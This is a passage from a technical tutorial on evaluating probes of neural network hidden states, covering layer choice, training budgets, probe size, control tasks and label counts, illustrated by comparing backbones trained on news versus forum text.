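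The choice of layer can reverse a comparison. Suppose the probes reach these accuracies, in per cent:

| Layer | News backbone | Forum backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73 | 71 |
| 16 | 80 | 77 |
| 24 | 78 | 82 |
| 32 | 74 | 79 |

If the experimenter had fixed the layer in advance, the news backbone would lead by 3 points at layer 16, and the forum backbone would lead by 5 at layer 32. Comparing each backbone's best layer gives the forum backbone a lead of 2 points.

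Using a fixed layer takes the least compute and involves no selection, so it cannot inflate the score. It suits someone who will use that layer anyway, for instance because a later system takes the final hidden state as its input. David and colleagues used layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, the last one, as a default. For comparing datasets in general, a fixed layer penalises a backbone that exposes the information at a different layer.

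Choosing each backbone's best layer on validation data is closer to the purpose of a dataset comparison, because it compares what the probe can extract from the best single layer of each backbone. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this to study factual knowledge, training one linear probe per layer and keeping the best on a development set of about 200 questions. But a small validation set can lead to a poor choice of layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B scored best on validation data for two of the ten probes, yet these probes barely separated lies from honest statements on most of the evaluations. The layers used for the main results ranged from 18 to 36.

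Reporting all layers avoids having to choose one and would expose such a failure, but it doesn't give a single answer when the curves cross, as they do in the table. Readers may also pick out the layer with the largest gap. The best default is to choose each backbone's layer on validation data, from the same candidate layers, and to publish the full curves as well.

### Why the test data must not choose the layer

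The highest of many test scores is partly luck. Suppose all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and the experimenter tests each on 500 reviews. The standard error $\sigma$ of each score is 1.8 points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best score would average about $2.07\sigma$ above the true accuracy, so the experimenter would report about 83.7 per cent.

In reality the errors are correlated, because the layers share the same test reviews and have similar states. If every pair of layers has a correlation of $\rho$, the expected inflation is approximately

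$$2.07\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.75$, the inflation falls to about 1.9 points, still nearly as large as the gap between the news and forum backbones. With 5,000 reviews, it would be 0.6 points.

Choosing the layer on test data inflates accuracy, and the inflation cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same for both backbones. A backbone with twenty almost equally good layers has more layers that could score highest by chance than one with a single clear peak. If both have the same true best accuracy, the comparison will tend to favour the backbone whose accuracy varies less across layers.

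Jeon and colleagues measured the effect on six EEG models, each in a pretrained and an untrained version, across three benchmarks. Let $M_s$ be the score at layer $s$, and $\hat{s}$ the layer with the best validation score. They define the selection penalty as

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}.$$

Over the 36 cases, it averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine cases, the intermediate layer chosen using test data appeared to outperform the output layer, but the one chosen using validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output layer.

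The penalty was largest on the benchmark with the least test data, averaging 0.075 on 159 recordings from four people, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 on benchmarks with 1,152 and 2,600 recordings. Not all of it is inflation, since a small validation set may also pick a layer that really is worse. The penalty also did not cancel out in comparisons between pretrained and untrained versions of a model. For one model on the smallest benchmark, choosing the layer on test data would have raised the pretrained version's score by 0.181 and left the untrained version's score unchanged.

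*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller effect, with the best layer's score differing from that of a layer chosen on other data by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. It probes twelve evenly spaced layers in every model, whereas in preliminary runs deeper models had more layers to choose from.

The chosen layer's validation score is inflated for the same reason, so it should not be the reported result. When *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) retested its chosen layers on separate data, nine of twelve models scored lower than they had on the validation data.

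With few labelled examples, a single validation split wastes data and makes the choice of hyperparameters noisy. Di Cicco had only 444 programming tasks and used nested cross-validation. Each of 50 random splits set aside a fifth of the tasks for testing. Di Cicco chose the layer and penalty strength by five-fold cross-validation on the remaining tasks, training the probe on four fifths of them and scoring it on the other fifth, in rotation. The probe with the chosen settings was then trained on all the remaining tasks and scored once on the test tasks.

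The average AUC (the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.881. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight, because all eight candidate layers were almost equally good. The score is sound, but a difference in the chosen layer, such as 29 for news and 30 for forum, would not show that the datasets had led the backbones to organise information differently.

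### When the same settings are not the same budget

Training both probes for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 may not give them an equal budget, because how far training progresses in 1,000 steps depends on the hidden states.

Suppose the forum backbone's states are the news backbone's states multiplied by $c$. A linear probe on the forum states can make the same predictions as one on the news states if its weights are divided by $c$. But under plain gradient descent, each gradient is $c$ times as large, and each change in the weights has $c$ times as much effect on the class scores. Training on the forum states with learning rate $\eta$ therefore works like training on the news states with learning rate $c^2\eta$. If $c = 2$, the forum probe learns four times as fast. It also needs weights half as large, so its L2 penalty is a quarter as large for the same predictions.

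Standardising removes this advantage, but it leaves the correlations between coordinates. When many coordinates rise and fall together, the states vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and gradient descent learns slowly in the directions with little variance. The effect is easiest to calculate for squared loss. After $T$ steps, the fraction of the error that remains in a direction with variance $v$ is

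$$(1-\eta v)^T .$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 steps, almost none of the error remains where $v = 1$, but 90 per cent remains where $v = 0.01$. Removing 90 per cent of the error where $v = 0.01$ would take about 2,300 steps. If the news backbone encodes sentiment in a low-variance direction and the forum backbone in a high-variance one, the forum backbone will score higher after a short training run, even if a fully trained probe would do equally well on both. States whose variance is spread more evenly across directions are called better conditioned.

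Before fitting the probe, Di Cicco's recipe keeps just enough directions to account for 95 per cent of the variance. In a comparison of datasets, this rule could keep 300 directions for one backbone and 900 for the other, giving the probes different numbers of parameters. Keeping the same number of directions for both backbones would avoid this.

Published learning rates suggest that the right value varies widely. For linear probes on image-recognition networks of the same architecture, *UniMoCo* (2021) uses a learning rate of 30 and *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) uses 0.3. On a single image dataset, *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies* (2022) uses 0.01 for its own method but found that 0.175 worked best for two others. These backbones were trained differently, so the figures do not show how much changing only the dataset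 would change the best rate.

### Fixed values or a fixed tuning procedure

One way to equalise the budget is to use the same training settings for every backbone. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains every linear probe for 100 epochs (passes over the training data) at a learning rate of 0.0003. *IConE* (2026) standardises the states and runs L-BFGS with the default penalty. The other is to run the same hyperparameter search for every backbone. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) tries three learning rates and three training lengths for each model and dataset, and keeps the best of the nine combinations.

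Fixed values are fair if both probes have finished learning by the end of training and the result barely changes with the penalty. They are also fair if the question is how much a probe can learn in a set number of steps, since learning speed is then part of what the experimenter wants to measure. Otherwise, they can favour the backbone they suit better.

A fixed tuning procedure is the better choice when the question is how much information a probe of a given size can extract. The experimenter must try the same candidate values for both backbones, run the same number of trials, and select on validation data. The range of values must also be wide enough. For example, if the news probe does best at the highest learning rate tried, a higher one might have done better, and the experimenter should extend the range for both backbones.

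David and colleagues train their linear probe on standardised hidden states at a learning rate of 0.001 for up to 1,000 epochs. Their MLP probe has 100 hidden units and trains on unstandardised states at a learning rate of 0.0001 for five epochs. They compared probes on one backbone, so differences in scale between backbones could not affect their results. Using the same MLP settings to compare two datasets would require standardising the states first.

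Epochs are also a poor measure of how much a probe has been trained. The linear probe processes all of its roughly 135,000 examples before each update, so 1,000 epochs make 1,000 updates. The MLP probe updates after every 64 examples, so its five epochs make about 10,500 updates.

The choice of solver can also affect accuracy. EleutherAI found that the same mean-pooled linear probe generally reached higher test accuracy with L-BFGS than with AdamW, a form of gradient descent. The simplest way to equalize budgets for linear probes is therefore to run a solver to convergence and tune only the penalty. MLP probes need a search over learning rates and training lengths, with several random starts for each backbone.

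After selection, the experimenter can keep the chosen probe, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* does, or retrain it on the training and validation data together, as *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) does. Retraining uses more labels, so the reported number of labelled examples should include the validation split. Either choice is fair if the experimenter applies it to both backbones.

The last step is to check whether the probes are under-trained. Gekhman and colleagues found that their probe did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, and concluded that it was not under-trained. This check shows that more labels would add little, but it doesn't test whether more training steps would help. The experimenter can test this by doubling the number of steps for both backbones and seeing whether the validation loss falls. If it falls only for the probe on the news backbone, the original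 budget favoured the forum backbone.

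## Choosing the size of the probe

A fully trained probe can be too small to extract what a backbone has computed, or so large that it performs computation the backbone should have done. Suppose every film review gives verdicts on the acting and the script, and the news backbone's hidden state contains both. Coordinate $a$ is 1 if the review praises the acting and 0 if it criticises it, and coordinate $b$ encodes the verdict on the script in the same way. All four combinations are equally common, and the label is whether the two verdicts match.

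As in the earlier example of "good" and "not good", a linear probe that minimises its loss does no better than guessing. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad h_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(b-a).$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0 when the verdicts match, and one of them is 1 when they differ. Their sum therefore determines the label, and the probe classifies every review correctly.

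Now suppose that the forum backbone has also computed a third coordinate, $m$, which is 1 when the verdicts match. A linear probe can read the label straight from $m$:

| Probe | News backbone ($a$, $b$) | Forum backbone ($a$, $b$, $m$) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 100% |
| MLP, two hidden units | 100% | 100% |

On the news backbone, the model extracted the two verdicts and the MLP probe compared them. On the forum backbone, the model did both steps. The linear probe detects this difference, but the MLP probe misses it. However, only the MLP probe would distinguish the news backbone from a third backbone that extracted neither verdict, because the linear probe would score 50 per cent on both.

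Something similar happens with real models. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compares linear probes with an MLP probe of 128 hidden units on a time series model. In three of the tasks, the probes predict quantities that a formula can compute from the raw series, such as its volatility. On these, the MLP probe was about as accurate at the embedding layer, before the model had done any real processing, as at its best layer. According to the paper, the MLP recovers the raw input from the embedding and applies the formula itself. The linear probe, by contrast, continued to improve after the model's feed-forward layers. Both probes' scores are inflated because they are the best test accuracy reached during training, but this is unlikely to explain the different patterns.

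### The case for small probes

Small probes measure what is easy to extract from the hidden states, and they have little capacity to learn the task themselves. Alain and Bengio justified linear probes by arguing that a deep classifier has to produce a final hidden state that a linear classifier can use. This argument is strongest when the hidden state feeds into a linear layer, as in the time-series model above.

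The case for a linear probe is weaker for intermediate layers, which pass their output to further nonlinear layers. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites the objection that there is little reason to expect hidden states to make information linearly separable, since most training does not aim for that. A linear probe may then rank two datasets by how linearly separable the relevant information happens to be.

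### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues, who define probing as estimating mutual information, recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the label given the hidden state and $q$ the probe's estimate of it. The probe's expected cross-entropy loss is

$$L_q = H(Y) - I(Z;Y) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

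$$I(Z;Y) \ge H(Y) - L_q .$$

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the question of whether the model or the probe did the task. They argue that if a probe can learn the task from the hidden states, those states encode what the task requires.

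A smaller probe can be more accurate than a larger one. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained probes to detect false answers in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. MLP probes rarely did much better than linear ones, and did far worse in several conditions with little data, probably because they overfitted the rarer class.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same equation to defend the question that Pimentel and colleagues reject. A low loss can come from high mutual information or from a small KL divergence, which means that the probe has learned the task well. The loss alone is not enough to distinguish between these causes.

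In a dataset comparison, the equation counts against using the strongest probe. Both backbones face the same labels, and their hidden states carry the same mutual information, so the first two terms cancel:

$$L_{\text{news}} - L_{\text{forum}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{news}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{forum}} .$$

The difference in loss comes entirely from how closely a probe of the given size approaches the best possible predictor on each backbone. A stronger probe shrinks both divergences from that predictor, and a perfect probe would reduce them to zero, making the two losses equal.

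### A range of sizes

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues propose varying the probe's complexity and reporting the whole trade-off between complexity and accuracy. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier that gives the best accuracy at each level of complexity. If the forum backbone's frontier lies above the news backbone's everywhere, the forum backbone gives higher accuracy at every probe size tested. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the curve in one number, though Pimentel and colleagues advise publishing the curve with it.

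The frontier depends on how the experimenter measures complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues use two properties of the weight matrix $W$. Its rank is the number of independent weighted sums of the hidden state that the probe can use. Its nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measures the size of the weights. Adding the nuclear norm to the training loss,

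$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i(W),$$

and raising $\lambda$ gives simpler and simpler probes. The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the hidden states, so backbones need standardised states before anyone compares their frontiers. In a two-class task such as sentiment, where $W$ can be a single row, the rank is always 1 and the nuclear norm is just the length of that row.

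For MLP probes, they measure complexity by the capacity to memorise. They shuffle the labels, train the probe on them, and record its accuracy on those same training examples. A stricter version also shuffles the words, so that the probe cannot use sentence structure to help it memorise. (Description length, another measure of complexity, depends on the number of labels.)

The results on simple tasks were strange. One task was to label words with their part of speech in five languages, using 100 linear probes for each combination of language and representation. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, gave higher accuracy than BERT's hidden states at every nuclear norm. So did fastText, a set of fixed word embeddings. The one-hot vectors did better partly because they could change during training, while BERT's states were fixed. But the main reason was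 that a simple probe gained little from context on this task, since a dictionary of the labels in the training data was enough to label 86 per cent of English words correctly.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues then tested full dependency parsing, which requires finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. BERT was clearly ahead in most languages, with a hypervolume of 0.57 against 0.40 for fastText in English, and 0.51 against 0.38 in Finnish. In Marathi, BERT was slightly behind, at 0.25 against 0.27. Easy tasks pose the same risk when comparing datasets. If word identity is nearly enough to predict the label, the frontiers of the news and forum backbones will almost coincide, even if one backbone learned much more about context.

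### Control tasks

Another way to judge a probe's size is to test whether it can learn something the backbone cannot have learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built such tests for part-of-speech tagging and dependency edge prediction, a simplified form of parsing.

The part-of-speech control gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same tag frequencies as in the real task. Every occurrence of the word then had that tag, whatever its context, so if "run" was assigned the adjective tag, it was labelled an adjective everywhere. The parsing control randomly gave each word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe can solve these tasks only by identifying the word and memorising its assigned tag or rule. Since words recur, the memorised labels also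 work on new sentences, and the highest possible accuracy is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training data.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers, using about 40,000 sentences to train the probes:

| Probe for part of speech | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
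|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP's extra 0.1 points of accuracy came with a much greater ability to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It made the linear probe more selective, but not the MLP. Penalising large weights could also raise selectivity, as could using fewer training sentences on the part-of-speech task, but only within a narrow range of settings.

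On dependency edges, an MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent accuracy, against 89.0 for a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the MLP scored higher on the control task than on the real one, so its selectivity was −0.7, against 6.6 for the bilinear probe. (The paper's text gives a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but its results table lists that figure for the bilinear probe with dropout.) Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and that an MLP can be worth using despite its lower selectivity.

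The probes' errors suggest that large probes do combine features, as in the example of the matching verdicts. The MLP often tagged the word "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP combined signs that the word was plural and that it was a name into a category that the context did not support.

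Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained baseline, in which a recurrent layer with random weights reads ELMo's trained word embeddings:

| Hidden states | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
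| Second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes are more accurate on the first layer than on the second, and an MLP probe is slightly more accurate even on the untrained baseline than on the second layer. The second layer leads in selectivity with both probes. The proposed explanation is that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there. The ranking did not reverse for the bilinear probe on dependency edges, where its selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

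The second layer's higher selectivity does not by itself make it a better representation of part of speech. If a probe can decode part of speech equally well from two hidden states, the one that also makes word identity easier to decode will have lower selectivity. Subtracting the control accuracy therefore penalises a backbone for keeping information that may be useful elsewhere. Reporting the control accuracy alongside the real accuracy is more informative than reporting only the difference.

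### What a control score measures

Control tasks are still standard, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. Control accuracy depends on more than the probe, although Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task is easy to misread as saying otherwise.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found otherwise. They compared ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. It trains a sequence of vectors, placed before the input, that leads a frozen GPT-2 model to output the label. They tested each method on the pretrained model and on one with random weights:

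| Method | Backbone | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Pretrained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| MLP probe | Pretrained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Linear probe | Pretrained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Prompting | Random weights | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| MLP probe | Random weights | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear probe | Random weights | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

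Prompting looks the most prone to learning the task by itself when judged by selectivity on the pretrained model, but the least prone when judged by accuracy on a model with random weights, where it barely beats always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues explain the contradiction by pointing out that control accuracy drops when the weights are random. The MLP probe's control accuracy fell from 69.58 to 45.71 per cent although the probe was the same, so control accuracy must depend on the hidden states too.

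In Li and colleagues' experiment, the random model was harder to memorise from than the pretrained one, but Hewitt and Liang found the opposite. Their linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7 per cent on the untrained baseline, 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second. Their baseline kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, which may have made words easier to identify, while Li and colleagues randomised the whole model. Because no general correction will work, an experimenter comparing datasets has to run the control task separately on the news backbone, the forum backbone and the untrained baseline.

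Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different control, which changes the hidden states and leaves the labels alone. A control function $c$ removes some information from the hidden state, for instance by replacing it with a fixed embedding of the current word. The gain is the mutual information lost:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Z;Y) - I(c(Z);Y).$$

In this example, the gain measures how much the surrounding sentence contributes to predicting the label. On part-of-speech tagging, the estimated gain from BERT was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that the probe on the full hidden states fell further short of the best possible predictor than the probe on the control did. On labelling dependencies, the estimated gain was positive in all eleven languages, but BERT's states had at most 12 per cent more information than the control.

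Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two approaches are nearly equivalent. If both use cross-entropy, each measures a difference between two losses, and its error is a difference between two KL divergences. They show that with ideal randomisation and identical probe settings, the two errors differ only by terms that do not depend on the hidden states. However, the derivation assumes the control labels are independent of the hidden states. In Hewitt and Liang's task, each word's label is random but fixed, so a hidden state that identifies the word also determines the label.

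The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on BERT with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within either approach gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. A better conclusion is that no two of these criteria reliably pick the same probe. The results under both approaches did support some of the same rough advice, including that smaller probes are generally better and that a small penalty on the weights helps.

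### Choosing the control

A control is useful only if it matches a shortcut that the probe could take. The obvious shortcut in part-of-speech tagging is word identity, but other tasks have different shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the second run gave the correct answer, and trained linear probes to predict this label. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by decoding the token's position.

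They adapted the control task to position in two ways. The origin control assigns one random label to all states at the same position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but randomizes which states succeed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, against 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. On one task, judging causes with Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probe did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.524 and a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control.

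For film reviews, the control needs to assign random labels to a unit that recurs across reviews. If each review got its own random label, a probe of any size would score about 50 per cent on held-out reviews, because the training labels would not help it predict the new ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control like this, shuffling labels between whole sequences. Its control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on a parity task where the real probes scored at least 0.9997. This shows that position does not explain the real score, but it does not test how much the probe can memorise.

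Assigning random labels by film is better. All reviews of a film then share a label, and the experimenter tests the probe on held-out reviews of the same films. Good films receive mostly positive reviews, so a probe might predict sentiment by recognising the film and learning whether its reviews are usually positive. If control accuracy is 58 per cent on the news backbone and 70 per cent on the forum backbone, films are easier to recognise from the forum backbone, and its lead on sentiment may come partly from that. Alternatively, the experimenter can test for memorisation of any kind by shuffling all labels and measuring accuracy on the training reviews, as *Pareto Probing* does.

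### Larger probes and untrained backbones

A larger probe also raises the score of an untrained backbone. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) pretrained the same eight-layer model with seven methods and compared each with a frozen model with random weights. They fitted linear probes and MLP probes with 512 hidden units on nine classification datasets.

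The untrained baseline scored higher with the MLP probe than with the linear probe on eight of the nine datasets. The largest gain was on recordings of heart sounds, from 66.63 to 73.37 per cent. Three of the pretraining methods had beaten the baseline there with linear probes, but all three fell just below it with MLP probes. Over all nine datasets, the pretrained models beat the baseline in 29 of 63 comparisons with linear probes and in 25 with MLP probes. This drop is small, and in four of the eight comparisons that the pretrained models no longer won, they trailed the baseline by less than 0.35 points.

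The larger probe sometimes widened the gap instead of narrowing it. On a dataset of hand gestures, the best pretraining method's lead over the baseline grew from 35.1 to 41.2 points. In forecasting, a denoising method beat the baseline on two of five datasets with linear probes and on all five with MLP probes, apparently because its hidden states contained useful information that a linear probe could not extract.

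Major and colleagues recommend reporting results from both probes, because the ranking of methods depends on which probe is used. They also used linear probes to compare pretraining datasets. Models pretrained on synthetic series were more accurate than models pretrained on an equal number of real series in 37 of 63 classification comparisons. Since the ranking of methods changed with the size of the probe, the ranking of datasets might change too.

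### A rule for choosing and reporting size

If a known system will read the hidden states, the probe should have the same form as that system's reading layer. Otherwise, the experimenter should use at least a linear probe and two sizes of MLP probe. Ten hidden units is a sensible small size, because Hewitt and Liang lost little accuracy with it, and a few hundred is a sensible large one. The experimenter should fix the sizes and decide which one will give the main result before seeing any test scores, then tune every probe by the same procedure on both backbones.

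The report should give each probe's parameter count and its accuracy on both backbones and the untrained baseline, with control accuracy alongside. The result might look like this, with invented numbers in per cent and control accuracy after the slash:

| Probe | Parameters | News | Forum | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8,194 | 75 / 58 | 81 / 59 | 60 / 57 |
| MLP, 10 units | 40,992 | 79 / 64 | 82 / 65 | 65 / 62 |
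| MLP, 256 units | 1,049,346 | 82 / 79 | 83 / 80 | 72 / 78 |

The forum backbone leads by 6 points with the linear probe and by 1 point with the largest MLP. Control accuracy is almost the same on both backbones, so easier recognition of films is unlikely to explain the lead. The untrained baseline gains 12 points between the smallest probe and the largest, which shows how much a large probe can do without pretraining. These scores would support the claim that training on forum text makes sentiment easier to extract from the hidden states, but not the broader claim that only the forum backbone learned about sentiment, because a large probe recovers nearly as much from the news backbone. If the order of the backbones reversed between probe sizes, any claim about which dataset was better would have to name the probe size.

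## Choosing the labelled examples

Even with probes of the same size, the number of labelled reviews can determine which backbone scores higher. A probe trained on many labels can learn a complicated rule or memorise particular cases, while one trained on few depends on information it can learn quickly. Where the labels come from also matters, because labels vary in quality and some may already appear in a backbone's pretraining text.

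### An untrained network that beat a trained one

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, ran an early controlled comparison of this kind, but varied the training task instead of the dataset. They trained networks to predict the next word, translate English into German, predict a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought), or reproduce the input sentence (autoencoding).

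All the networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time, and their hidden states had 1,000 coordinates. To match genre and quantity, Zhang and Bowman trained networks for every task on 1 million and on 5 million sentences from one collection of translated news text. For the tasks other than translation, they also used 15 million and 63 million sentences. The match was imperfect because the language models lacked the separate decoder that generates the output sentence in the other networks.

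The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It predicted either each word's part of speech (45 tags) or its "supertag" (1,327 labels that describe how the word combines with others in the sentence). Zhang and Bowman trained it on all the labelled sentences, on 10 per cent of them, and on 1 per cent (about 400 sentences). The table gives part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer for some of the networks. The autoencoder and translation model in the table have no attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder look back at individual input words.

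| Network and pretraining sentences | All labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Autoencoder, 5 million | 92.1 | 89.6 | 81.1 |
| Translation, 1 million | 95.0 | 93.4 | 89.9 |
| Forward language model, 1 million | 94.5 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| Bidirectional language model, 5 million | 96.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 |
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

With all labels, the untrained network beats the autoencoder by 1.6 points. With 1 per cent of them, it loses by 6.6 points and falls below the simple rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. Two trained networks also change places. The translation model leads the forward language model by 0.5 points with all labels and trails it by 1.9 points with 1 per cent. (Each comes from a single training run, so the half-point lead may be chance.)

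The bidirectional language model, which combines a forward and a backward model, stays ahead at every label count, but its lead over the untrained network grows from 2.5 points to 19.5 as labels become scarcer. Zhang and Bowman's main conclusion therefore holds when the label count changes. Bidirectional language models trained on 1 million sentences gave better results than translation models trained on 5 million or skip-thought models trained on 63 million. However, the measured benefit of pretraining depends almost entirely on the number of labels used.

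Zhang and Bowman suggested that the untrained network scored highly because a probe trained on many labels identifies the neighbouring words from the hidden state and memorises which tags go with which combinations of words. They tested part of this idea by training the same kind of probe to identify a word a fixed distance away. For the sentence "I love NLP" and a distance of two words back, the probe receives the hidden state at "NLP" and must output "I". The possible answers were about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the labelled text.

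Every trained network did worse on this test than the untrained ones. Random weights mix the words but leave them recoverable, whereas training appears to replace some of the exact wording with grammatical information. Memorising combinations works only if the same combinations recur in the probe's training sentences, and 400 sentences contain few of them. This shortcut would explain both the tagging probe's high score with all labels and its collapse with 1 per cent, though the test does not prove that the probe used it.

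The same thing could happen with the news and forum backbones. If training on news text led its backbone to keep more of the exact wording, the news probe could catch up as labels were added, even if the backbone had computed nothing about sentiment. A control task can detect this shortcut at one label count, and varying the count shows when the shortcut starts to help the probe.

### The learning curve

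Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's loss on new examples against the number of labelled examples it trained on. An ordinary probing score is one point on this learning curve. Mutual information corresponds to the curve's limit for a probe that can represent any function and has unlimited labels. The news and forum backbones have the same mutual information with the label, so their curves for such a probe would eventually meet. More labels can therefore erase a difference between backbones, just as a larger probe can. For a probe of limited size, the curves may level off at different losses, which give each backbone's usable information.

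Curves can also cross, as they do in an example by Whitney and colleagues that compares a noisy copy of the label with a raw string of $d$ bits. The crossing is easy to calculate because each labelled string gives one linear equation about which positions determine the label.

With $d = 100$ and a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a learner with 50 labels scores 90 per cent from the noisy copy and about 50 per cent from the string. With 110 labelled random strings, the equations have a unique solution about 99.9 per cent of the time, and the string then gives perfect accuracy. This assumes the learner solves the equations by Gaussian elimination. An MLP probe trained by gradient descent might need far more labels, so the example shows that the two accuracy curves can cross, but not how many labels a real probe would need before they did.

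Whitney and colleagues then found crossings on real data. They trained an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 512 units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They compared three representations of the images: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify photographs, and the eight numbers to which a variational autoencoder (VAE) compressed each digit. The table gives the probe's loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

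| Representation | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 |
| VAE | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The VAE representation has the lowest loss with 60 labels and the highest with 31,936. It has only eight coordinates, so a probe can learn from a few labels roughly which values belong to which digit, but the compression probably discards details that would help with harder cases. The representation's width also changes the size of the probe, whose first layer has 4,608 parameters for the VAE and 401,920 for either of the others. Two backbones with the same architecture would have probes of the same size.

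### The online code

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces the score at one label count with a total over the whole learning curve. It measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, an efficient code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for that label, which is the probe's cross-entropy loss on it. A good probe therefore compresses the labels, but the receiver must have the same probe to decode them.

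The online code solves this problem without sending the probe's weights. If Alice has the reviews and their labels and Bob has only the reviews, both can compute the hidden states.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random seed, its training procedure and a division of the reviews into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without any model, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes.
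3. Each of them trains the agreed probe on all the labels sent so far, so they end up with identical probes.
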